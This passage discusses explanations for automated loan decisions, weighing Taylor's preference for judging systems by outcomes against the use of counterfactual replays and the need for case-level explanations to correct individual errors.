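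Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a short loan history made the difference. The history might matter because it predicts responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second reason is arguably less fair, but the applicant gets the same explanation in both cases. Taylor thinks it makes little sense to ask an automated system for its reasons, and that the company behind it often keeps its own reasons secret. Requiring companies to disclose their reasons would subject them to more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor therefore recommends judging these systems by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favor the rich.

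Taylor also doubts that anyone can reliably tell which factors made a difference in a complex system. Replays weaken this objection for agents, because an evaluator could vary an applicant's wealth while keeping the loan history fixed and see whether the recommendation changes. The replays would show which criterion to ask the bank about, but only the bank can explain why it chose that criterion.

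Outcome statistics can reveal unfairness that no single case shows. But a bank whose decisions are fair on average may still have refused one applicant because its agent opened the wrong file. That applicant needs an explanation of that decision to get the refusal corrected.
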